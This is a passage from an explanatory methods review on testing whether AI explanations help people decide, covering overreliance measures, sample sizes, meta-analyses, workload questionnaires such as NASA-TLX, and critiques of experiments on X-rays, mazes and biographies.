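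The logic questions had four possible answers, which reduces how often chance agreement with the AI is counted as overreliance. On a yes-or-no question, someone who ignores the advice and is right 70% of the time will still give the same answer as a mistaken AI in 30% of cases, and researchers will count these as overreliance. With four options, the figure drops to 10% if the person's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. Having more options also separates noticing a mistake from correcting it. A person who rejects "positive" has automatically chosen "negative" when those are the only options, but a person who rejects answer B still has to find the right one among three others.

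Researchers can ask people to answer before seeing the advice or show them the advice immediately, but they should use the same procedure in both groups. If only the group with explanations had to answer first, any difference between the groups might come from the extra thinking rather than the explanations.

Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. Such feedback teaches people how far to trust the AI even if they never read an explanation, so it may shrink the difference between the groups with and without explanations. Many jobs also don't provide such immediate feedback. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out, so a test meant for radiologists should probably leave feedback out.

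Pay can discourage people from copying the AI. In the review tasks, participants earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they exceeded 90% accuracy or a dollar if they exceeded 95%. Accepting every answer from an AI with 84% accuracy would earn neither bonus. The pay scheme for the logic questions discouraged copying less. It offered bonuses of one, two and three dollars for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, so a participant who copied the AI throughout and got 65% right would have received two dollars.

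### Different people or the same people

In a between-person design, researchers randomly assign people to see either advice alone or explained advice. In a within-person design, everyone works under both conditions. The within-person design needs fewer participants, because differences in skill largely cancel out when researchers compare each person with themselves. But people carry what they learned in one condition into the next. If half of them start with explanations and half without, the effect of practice averages out, but people who start with explanations may still remember what they learned about the AI once the explanations are gone.

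In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has advanced) from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. Each participant completed the task three times in the same order, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with similar parts of images from the AI's training data, much as a clinician might recall a 30-week fetus that looked similar.

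The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 days with the AI's estimate (p = 0.008). Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The AI's own average error was 9.4 days. The task was unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Six clinicians did better in the third stage than in the second and four did worse. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another went from 97% to 69% and commented that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between helpfulness ratings and the change in error),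 but nothing that Nicolson and colleagues had asked about beforehand, including experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

The explanations always came last, so their effect is mixed up with that of practice. By the third stage, the clinicians had already judged what seem to be the same images twice and had spent a stage getting used to the AI's estimates. Boredom could have had the opposite effect to practice. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may have grown more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. The individual differences are also hard to interpret, since some clinicians would presumably have done better or worse in a second session with advice alone.

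The sample is too small to determine the average effect, even if practice made no difference. The average of the ten individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues published is an improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

Either of two changes would have made the design more informative. Half the clinicians could have used the explanations in the second stage and advice alone in the third. Or a separate group could have worked with advice alone in both stages, and the researchers could have subtracted that group's improvement from that of the clinicians who received explanations.

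### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers assign 200 people to advice alone and 200 to explained advice, and each person makes 20 decisions. The first group gets 78% right and the second 79%. If the researchers treat the 4,000 decisions in each group as independent, the standard error of the difference, which indicates how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 4,000 + 0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

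But decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is only 0.05, the variance of the difference grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, or about 1.4, which brings it to roughly 1.3 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.5, so the researchers can't tell whether the explanation helped.

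Researchers would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point. Recruiting more people improves precision more than giving each person more cases. Doubling the number of people reduces the standard error from 1.3 to 0.9 points, while doubling the cases per person reduces it to 1.1.

Estimates of overreliance are even less precise. If the AI is wrong in four of the 20 cases, each group makes only 800 decisions about wrong advice. With overreliance at around 70% and the same correlation, the margin of error for the difference between groups is nearly five points.

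### Results from many experiments

Few experiments are large enough to detect small effects, so researchers combine their results in meta-analyses. These usually report standardised mean differences, which are the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the invented test above, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be 1.3 points.

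Schemmer and colleagues found 393 articles but could use only nine. The largest later synthesis on explanations, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), includes 27 articles. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covers AI assistance in general, with 370 results from 106 experiments. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

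| Meta-analysis | Against people alone | Against advice alone | Against the better of people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

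The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows cover explained advice, and the last two cover people working with AI, with or without explanations.

People clearly do better with explained advice than without any help, but nearly all of the gain seems to come from the advice. Schemmer and colleagues estimated the effect of adding explanations to advice from only 11 comparisons, some with fewer than 20 people in a group. They counted confidence scores as explanations, and two of the comparisons, which together carried a fifth of the weight, tested only a confidence score. They also had to leave out the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because everyone in it who received advice also saw a confidence score and so, by their definition, an explanation. Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice alone, and had 68 comparisons with about 7,700 participants.

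Haag's estimate is more precise, but it may still be too high. The estimated effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Common problems were unclear random assignment, the exclusion of more than 10% of participants from the analysis, and the lack of a published plan.

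Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, makes some of these problems easier to detect. A useful plan for a test of explanations includes the main measure, the comparison group, the rules for excluding participants and the smallest gain that would matter in practice. But Haag's results don't prove that preregistration leads to smaller effects, because Haag did not mark down studies whose only fault was a missing plan.

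An average can also hide explanations that work well in particular settings. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Haag found less variation, and most of it came from five unusual results. Removing them left the estimated average effect almost unchanged at 0.10. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones, but the intervals overlapped widely and the differences were not significant.

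Haag and Schemmer et al. both excluded within-person experiments and considered only tasks in which people sort cases into categories. Their results may not apply to tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as gestational age, or to explanations meant to teach users something for later.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, and suggested that researchers might shift their attention elsewhere. But in 2026, they found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). Neither finding is strong evidence, because both come from comparing different experiments. Those with explanations may also have had better AI, easier tasks or more motivated participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 finding exploratory and did not correct it for the number of factors they examined.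 They also measured the gain against people working alone, so it includes the effect of the advice itself. Haag's estimate is a better guide to how well explanations work, because it comes from comparing groups within the same experiments.

### What an ideal user could gain

If a test finds no benefit, the explanation may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use what it contained. Guo and colleagues try to distinguish these possibilities by calculating what an ideal user could achieve. Their behavioural value is the difference an explanation makes to people's actual decisions. They also define an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with the explanation, and a "human-complementary value", which is the part of the possible improvement that people's existing decisions do not capture.

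If R again stands for the score an ideal reasoner can expect from a given set of information, one way to write this value is

R(person's decision, explanation) − R(person's decision)

Suppose people with advice alone judge 78 of 100 X-rays correctly. In ten of the 100, the heatmap explaining the AI's advice highlights a label at the edge of the image instead of the lungs. The AI is wrong in eight of these ten cases, and people follow it in all ten, so they get only two right. An ideal user who knew this pattern would reverse the AI's decision whenever the heatmap highlighted the label. They would get eight of the ten right and raise the total from 78 to 84, so the explanation could improve accuracy by up to six percentage points. If people who see the heatmaps get 79 right, they gain only one of those six points, and training them to look for highlighted labels might be worthwhile. If the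 ideal user could gain only half a point, redesigning the display would be a waste of time.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Guo and colleagues that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the AI's output. Here the ideal user starts only with a person's decision, which may not reflect everything in the X-ray.

The calculation assumes that researchers know how often each kind of explanation goes with each outcome. This is manageable for a label that is either on or off, but every full heatmap is unique, and a flexible statistical method will find coincidental patterns in 100 X-rays. Researchers can guard against this by finding patterns in one set of cases and calculating the gain in another. They also need a test set that resembles everyday work. If they add AI mistakes to it, the heatmap will seem more useful for catching mistakes than it would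 be in practice.

Another assumption is that everyone agrees on how to score the decisions. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as ordering a needless scan, an explanation that prevents needless scans may have little value even though it improves accuracy.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which uses a similar approach, explains that the ideal user is only a standard of comparison, so real people need not reason like one. The researchers also used the approach to design an explanation that shows what the information in a case reveals about the true outcome as well as the AI's prediction. In their experiment, performance was better with this explanation than with an established type. They have not yet tested it in real workplaces, where people may have information that the AI lacks.

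The answer is reasonable, but it means that a large gap between ideal and actual users does not prove that better design could close it, because the useful pattern may be too subtle for anyone to see. Comparing users with an ideal reasoner can also miss benefits. An ideal reasoner already knows what a fetus looks like at 30 weeks and would learn nothing from the matching images that Nicolson and colleagues showed. The sonographers had no training in judging age by eye, so the examples might have taught them something useful.

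The ideal user also reads and interprets every explanation without spending any time or effort. Researchers can subtract a time penalty from the score, but they would need another way to account for mental effort.

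## Measuring the mental effort an explanation takes

Researchers measure mental effort indirectly. They can ask people how hard they worked, time them, give them a second task to do at the same time, or record physical signs such as pupil size. The results often disagree, partly because things other than effort also affect each measure.

All of these methods measure the effort of the whole task with the explanation on the screen, so they combine the effort an explanation adds with the effort it saves. As with accuracy, the relevant comparison is between advice with an explanation and advice alone.

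### Asking people how hard they worked

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. According to NASA, Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s for people who operate machines. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on ratings of ten workload factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished questionnaire has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

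People rate each subscale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they then go through every possible pair of subscales and choose the one that mattered more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so

overall workload = sum of (rating × number of times chosen) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX.

Suppose a radiologist rates mental demand at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 40, time pressure at 30, performance at 30 and physical demand at 10. (A high performance rating means the person felt unsuccessful.) The raw TLX is 240 ÷ 6 = 40. If a confusing heatmap raises mental demand from 70 to 82 and changes nothing else, the raw TLX rises only to 42. Even if the radiologist chose mental demand in all five of its pairs, the weighted score rises by only four points. An explanation can therefore make people think noticeably harder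 without raising the total much.

Reporting the subscales separately solves this problem, as long as researchers choose their main subscale in advance. The mental demand subscale is closest to cognitive load. On the effort subscale, people rate how hard they had to work, which is closer to mental effort.

The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) reviews the questionnaire's original documentation and notes that it includes a test of validity but no measure of reliability. The documentation also has no statistical test of how the six items group together, which would help to show whether averaging them makes sense.

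Fred Paas, who later helped to develop cognitive load theory, introduced a much shorter measure in 1992. It has a single question, in which people rate how much mental effort they invested on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". It takes only seconds, so researchers can use it after every case, whereas people usually complete the NASA-TLX after a whole block of cases. The Paas scale doesn't separate effort spent on the task from effort spent on the explanation, and it doesn't measure frustration or time pressure.

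Both questionnaires rely on people noticing and remembering how hard they worked. People also judge effort against their own expectations, so two users who worked equally hard may give different ratings. Testing everyone both with and without explanations largely removes this second problem, but it brings back the practice effects of within-person designs.

### Response times, second tasks and bodily signals

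Response time doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it is only loosely related to effort. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarizing an article, either alone or with a chatbot. After each task, they answered five of the six NASA-TLX questions. Tasks that took longer tended to get higher workload ratings, but the correlation was only 0.26, so time accounted for about 7% of the variation in the ratings.

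The chatbot lowered the average effort rating by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but people who had it were no faster overall. They saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones. People who predicted the times beforehand expected AI-assisted work to take almost a minute less than it did, although their predictions for working alone were accurate on average. Yu and colleagues suspect that people mistake saved effort for saved time. If so, researchers need to time users to find out whether an explanation saves time, and ask them separately about effort.

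A second task measures how much mental capacity the main task leaves unused. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used a standard version of this method from research on driver distraction. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the participant responded by pressing a button worn on the thumb. When the main task takes up more capacity, people respond later or miss the vibration.

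White and colleagues discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental, counted a signal as missed if no response came within 2.5 seconds, and compared the remaining reaction times. A vibration suits tests of visual explanations because, unlike a flashing light, it doesn't draw people's eyes away from the explanation.

Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code. For three of the pieces, they could consult a chatbot on a second screen. They then answered four questions about each piece without the chatbot. Reaction times were 11.2% slower for the pieces with AI help, and still 6.9% slower during the questions. The students scored almost the same with AI help (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23).

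The students' NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.180). White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra load, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The experiment produced 8,048 usable reaction times but only about 120 completed questionnaires, so it was much better at detecting a difference in reaction times than in ratings. The students also filled in the questionnaire after answering the questions, which may have made it harder to remember reading the code.

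The vibration test also has problems. Typing interferes with pressing the button, and only students with the chatbot had to type. White and colleagues excluded the periods of typing; if they had included them, the slowdown would have been 13.5%. Responding to the signals is also an extra demand, which could change how people use an explanation. And researchers can't tell from a slow reaction what the person was busy with. White and colleagues acknowledge that higher load can reflect engagement that helps people remember what they read. They could not check whether this had happened, because the scores were too close to the maximum.

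Bodily measures don't interrupt people or require them to assess their own effort. Pupils widen slightly when people think hard, and researchers can also track heart rate or record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). But pupils also narrow in bright light, so a bright heatmap could shrink them even if it were hard to understand. Stress can also raise heart rate without any extra thinking. White and colleagues point out that eye trackers and EEG equipment are often expensive, hard to calibrate and sensitive to noise. Eye trackers can at least show whether people looked at the explanation.

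### What low effort can mean

Low effort may mean that an explanation was easy to understand or that people didn't read it. In both cases, people rate their effort as low, answer quickly and have plenty of capacity left for a second task. The explanation may also have persuaded people to stop checking the AI's answer, which would reduce their effort below what they spend when they get the answer without an explanation.

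Measuring overreliance, or how often people accept the AI's mistakes, helps to distinguish these possibilities. If effort falls and people still catch as many mistakes, the explanation has probably made checking easier. If effort falls and overreliance rises, people are probably checking less. If neither effort nor overreliance changes, people may not have read the explanation.

Researchers can also look for direct evidence that people read the explanation. They can put it behind a button and count how often people open it, or ask a question about its content after a few cases. A stricter test is to show an explanation that belongs to a different case and see whether anyone notices. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, used screen recordings to count how often clinicians inspected individual points on a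 chart of a patient's predicted risk. Senior clinicians inspected points more than three times as often as junior ones, though the recordings covered only three junior clinicians.

Handing work over to an AI can also lower effort. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 18.5% of the prompts were copies of the task instructions. Copying lowered the workload rating by a further 0.14 points but did not save a significant amount of time.

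High effort is just as ambiguous, because someone who carefully compares a heatmap with the X-ray may work as hard as someone who can't make sense of the colours.

### Combining effort and performance

In 1993, Paas and van Merriënboer proposed a formula that combines effort and performance in a single efficiency score:

E = (zP − zM) ÷ √2

Here zP is standardized performance and zM is standardized mental effort. To standardize a score, researchers subtract the average for the whole experiment and divide by the standard deviation, so a zP of 1 means performance was one standard deviation above average. E is zero when performance and effort are equally far above average or equally far below it. On a graph of zP against zM, E is the distance from the line where the two are equal, which is why the formula contains √2.

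Suppose researchers compare a short explanation with a detailed one:

| | zP | zM | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 ÷ √2 = 0.71 |
| Detailed explanation | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 ÷ √2 = −0.14 |

Users were slightly more accurate with the detailed explanation, but they worked so much harder that it comes out as less efficient.

The formula assumes that one standard deviation of performance is worth one standard deviation of effort. If the standard deviations are 10 percentage points of accuracy and 1.5 points on the effort scale, users of the detailed explanation were one percentage point more accurate and rated their effort about two points higher. A clinic that screens hundreds of routine images a day may prefer the short explanation. A doctor deciding whether to operate may think the extra accuracy is worth the effort, but the detailed explanation would score higher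 only if the formula weighted performance more than 13 times as heavily as effort.

The standard deviations also depend on who took part and which explanations the researchers included. On an easy task where almost everyone scores between 94% and 96%, a difference of one percentage point can change the efficiency score as much as ten points would on a harder task, so scores from different experiments are not comparable. E is also zero both for people who try hard and do well and for people who barely try and do badly, so researchers should always report effort and performance separately as well.

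### Chest X-rays and medical students

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) used a version of this formula to compare five types of explanation. Herm recruited 271 medical students online and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged from six chest X-rays whether the patients had Covid-19. One X-ray came without an explanation (the baseline), and each of the others came with a different type. After every answer, the students rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

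| Type | What it explained | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time | Herm's efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds | −0.34 |
| How | How the AI works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds | −0.15 |
| How-to | What change to the image would alter the AI's answer | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds | −0.11 |
| What-else | Which similar images lead to similar answers | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds | −0.08 |
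| Why-not | Why the AI did not give a different answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds | 0.23 |
| Why | Which parts of the image the AI used | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds | 0.34 |

On these figures, students given "why" explanations, a type of feature-based explanation, were more accurate, took less than half as long and reported far less effort. Herm concludes that explanations reduce cognitive load and improve performance.

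The efficiency scores need some caution, because Herm changed the formula to include time. As printed, it multiplies standardized performance by standardized speed before subtracting effort:

(zP × z-speed − zM) ÷ √2

Because the formula multiplies accuracy by speed, someone one standard deviation below average in both gets −1 × −1 = 1, the same score as someone one standard deviation above average in both. Subtracting time as a separate term would avoid this. The flaw doesn't affect the main ranking, because "why" explanations had the best results for effort, accuracy and time, "why-not" explanations had the second best, and the baseline had the worst. Only the position of "what-else" explanations depends on how the formula treats time, because students were more accurate with them than with "how" or "how-to" explanations but also slower.

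A more serious problem is that the explained images may have revealed the AI's answer. The AI classified 96% of its validation images correctly, so students who could tell what it had decided would have done very well by copying it. The paper doesn't say whether they could. Its example of a "why" explanation says only that the marked area was relevant to the AI's decision. But with just two possible answers, it is hard to explain why the AI did not choose "healthy" without revealing that it chose "infected".

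This is more worrying given the students' baseline accuracy of 49%, which is about what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. They apparently couldn't recognise Covid-19 by themselves, and Herm seems not to have shown them the AI's answer at baseline. Marking part of the lung shows such students where to look, but not what an infection looks like. The jump to 87% is easier to understand if the marking also hinted at the answer, in which case the comparison measured the combined effect of advice and explanation.

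Each type of explanation also had only two versions, one with an infected chest and one with a healthy chest. A doctor checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but a few unusually clear images could still account for some of the differences. Herm did not measure reliance either, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations that felt easiest would have helped students catch a wrong answer.

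Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 (p = 0.024) between effort and accuracy as evidence that lower effort leads to better performance. This correlation uses only seven points, each giving the share of correct answers at one effort level. The p-value exactly matches a correlation of this size over seven points. Averaging 1,476 answers into seven points removes most of the variation between individual answers, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well effort predicts whether a particular student is right.

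It also doesn't show that low effort causes accuracy. The "why" explanations had lower effort ratings and more correct answers than the baseline, which could produce the correlation even if effort made no difference within either group. Accuracy was not highest among the 46 answers with the lowest effort rating. Herm suggests this may be because there were few such answers, or because people are careless when a task demands very little.

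### Explanations and AI help in general

Other experiments have had less striking results, but not all of them tested explanations. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* and *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) both compared explained advice with advice alone. The experiments by Zhu, Yu and White compared AI help with no AI help.

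| Experiment | Comparison | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability and AI Confidence* | Explained diagnosis against diagnosis alone | No significant change in mental demand; more stress with one version | Not compared by type of explanation |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Explained settings against settings alone | Lower mental demand and effort; no significant change in raw TLX | More successes |
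| Zhu and colleagues | Clinical AI tool against patient record | Lower raw TLX | No significant change in accuracy or time |
| Yu and colleagues | Chatbot against working alone | Lower ratings | No faster overall |
| White and colleagues | Chatbot against working alone | Slower reactions; no significant change in ratings | Same scores |

In the breast cancer study, 28 clinicians diagnosed ultrasound images in rounds of ten, first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and then with more and more detail about that diagnosis. Mental demand was slightly lower in all three rounds with added detail than with the diagnosis alone, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that its most detailed explanation increased mental demand, but demand in that round was 0.11 points lower than with the diagnosis alone, on a five-point scale (p = 0.501).

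Stress rose by 0.39 points when the AI displayed probabilities and marked the suspected tumour (p = 0.015). This was the only significant result among six comparisons, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. All participants completed the rounds in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected both measures.

Chakraborty and colleagues asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg cooker to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI suggested values for six settings, such as the egg's weight and the altitude, but some were slightly off. Participants had up to five attempts per egg. They cooked three eggs with only the suggested values and then three with an explanation, given as a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Average mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 and effort from 64.3 to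 57.7, with no significant differences between the three formats.

Because the explained eggs always came last, practice may account for part of the improvement. The explanations also contained better advice than the suggested values. They showed which settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. For an ostrich egg, the AI suggested a starting temperature of 32°C, while the explanation gave a range of 32 to 34°C, which included the right value, 34°C. Participants therefore had fewer possibilities to try, which would reduce effort even if they understood nothing about how the AI arrived at its suggestions.

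The overall workload score did not change significantly, but this may be because of how the researchers scored it. Participants felt more successful with explanations, and their average performance rating rose from 37.4 to 54.4. Higher ratings meant better performance here, so the researchers needed to reverse this subscale before averaging it with the others. Without the reversal, the 17-point improvement would count as extra workload and cancel most of the combined 20.5-point fall in mental demand, effort and frustration. Leaving aside changes in physical demand and time pressure, the raw TLX score would fall by only 0.6 points without the reversal, compared with more than six points with it.

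The experiments on AI help can't show what an explanation adds to advice. Students in the code-reading experiment often asked the chatbot to explain the code, and about a quarter mostly read its answers instead of the code. But those answers explained a program, not why the AI had produced a particular output. The extra mental load may have come from writing prompts, switching between screens or comparing the chatbot's answers with the code.

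Zhu and colleagues tested a tool that predicts the risk of death for kidney patients and of premature birth in pregnancy. Sixteen clinicians judged five cases with the tool and five with a static summary of the patient's record, and about half of them started with the tool. Their average raw TLX was 41.6 with the tool and 47.5 without it (p = 0.023). Time per case was almost the same in the 12 sessions with usable recordings (118 and 113 seconds). Accuracy was 72.5% with the tool and 62.5% without it, but the researchers could compare it for only eight clinicians, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.619).

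The tool showed a predicted risk, the factors behind it and a written recommendation. It also plotted the patient's test results over time, while clinicians without the tool had to find trends in tables. The graph might have saved effort even without the AI.

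## Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty

How much effort people save by accepting an AI's answer depends on the task. DARPA's programme concluded that explanations help only if the task is hard enough, but two experiments on overreliance seem to have conflicting results on this. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI, and explanations clearly helped only in the hardest mazes. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), people worked out someone's profession from a short biography, and explanations helped them reject wrong answers when the decision was easy, but not when it was hard.

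Both results could be right, because a large maze is hard in a different way from an ambiguous biography.

### Mazes of three sizes

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would notice the mistake.

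Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people online for five studies. In the first, 340 people saw the AI's suggestion either alone or with a highlighted path. Half of each group solved 30 mazes of 10×10 squares (easy) or 25×25 (medium), six with wrong suggestions. The other half solved 50×50 mazes (hard), which took so long that each person did only 15, three with wrong suggestions.

In the second study, another 170 people read the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The researchers compared them with the people who had seen highlighted paths in the first study. In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, half of them with highlighted paths. Everyone earned a bonus of one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

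| Comparison | Mazes | Ratio of the odds of accepting wrong advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone against highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Suggestion alone against highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Suggestion alone against highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| The same, repeated in the fourth study | Hard | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
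| Written directions against highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| One-cent against 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

(The odds are the chance of accepting wrong advice divided by the chance of rejecting it. The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, converted here into ratios.)

The highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, but there was little overreliance to reduce in the easy ones. Among people who saw only the suggestion, the odds of accepting a wrong one were about 53 times as high in medium mazes as in easy ones. For example, if they accepted half of the wrong suggestions in medium mazes, they would accept only about 2% in easy ones.

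The paths may still have had an effect in the smaller mazes. The estimated effect in medium mazes is in the same direction as in hard ones, and the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect found in hard ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues report no direct test of whether the effect was larger in hard mazes than in the others.

Written directions contain the same steps as a highlighted path, but readers have to keep their place in a long list while tracing each step on the maze. This is the split attention that Sweller's group found in geometry lessons. People with written directions accepted wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. The comparison with highlighted paths is a little less secure than a randomized one would be, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

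In the third study, overreliance fell to 0% among 15 people who solved hard mazes in which the highlighted path turned blue after going through a wall. Another 16 people saw the path stop at the wall. The researchers compared both groups with the 255 people who had solved hard mazes in the first two studies. The 15 people saw only about 45 wrong suggestions between them. If each person tended to treat all three of theirs the same way, the true rate of overreliance could still be as high as 18%. Software that can detect where a path goes through a wall can also detect that its answer is wrong, so a real product could simply correct the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the study exploratory and conclude only that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong.

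The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The study adjusted the offer after each choice to find the point at which a person valued both options equally. In medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8), or about two cents. They also gave up 17.0 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one (5.2 to 28.7). These figures may be too low because, under the adjustment rule as printed, the offer would end at about 33 credits instead of near zero for someone who chose the explanation every time.

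### Task complexity and decision difficulty

A 50×50 maze takes a lot of searching, but anyone who searches for long enough will find one clear answer. This kind of difficulty is called task complexity. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study what they call decision difficulty, where several answers seem plausible however much work people do. For example, two medical scans may take equally long to examine, but the diagnosis can be obvious in one and uncertain in the other.

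Task complexity and uncertainty can affect people differently. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) studied groups who made decisions with an AI. More of either lowered the groups' accuracy and made them disagree with the AI more often, but greater complexity made them more efficient, while greater uncertainty made them less efficient.

Zhang and colleagues first tried asking people to rate the difficulty of each decision, but the ratings drifted as people saw more cases. Instead, they measured how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If a is the share of people who chose the commonest answer and k is the number of possible answers, the difficulty score is

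d = 1 − (a − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. Suppose 60% of people read a biography and choose "surgeon" from five professions. Then a = 0.6 and k = 5, so

d = 1 − (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

The score measures disagreement rather than error, so a decision counts as easy if nearly everyone chooses "surgeon" for a person who is really a physician. The score also requires many raters. When 12 people guess at random among five answers, the most common answer usually gets four or five votes, which gives a score of 0.83 or 0.73 instead of 1.

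The professions in the experiment were teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. The researchers began with 30 biographies that their AI had misclassified and asked 12 volunteers to label them. They dropped the 11 for which the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's, because agreement with the AI on those would not have shown that it had influenced anyone. From the remaining 19, they chose 14 that covered a range of difficulty.

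In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the 14 difficult biographies separately for each of 200 participants, who labelled nine of them without help. Participants then judged 19 biographies with the AI, which was wrong on the five remaining difficult ones and right on 14 others. For 97 people, the AI's answer came with highlights marking the words that counted most for and against it. The shuffling let the researchers calculate difficulty from the same people's answers without showing anyone a biography twice.

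People accepted wrong advice much more often on hard decisions than on easy ones. Highlights made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy decisions, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose. The odds ratio for the interaction between highlights and difficulty was 0.11 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.64, p = 0.039). In the fitted model, the odds of accepting wrong advice at a difficulty score of zero seem to be about three times as high without highlights as with them. The two groups accepted wrong advice equally often at a score of around 0.5, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted it slightly more often.

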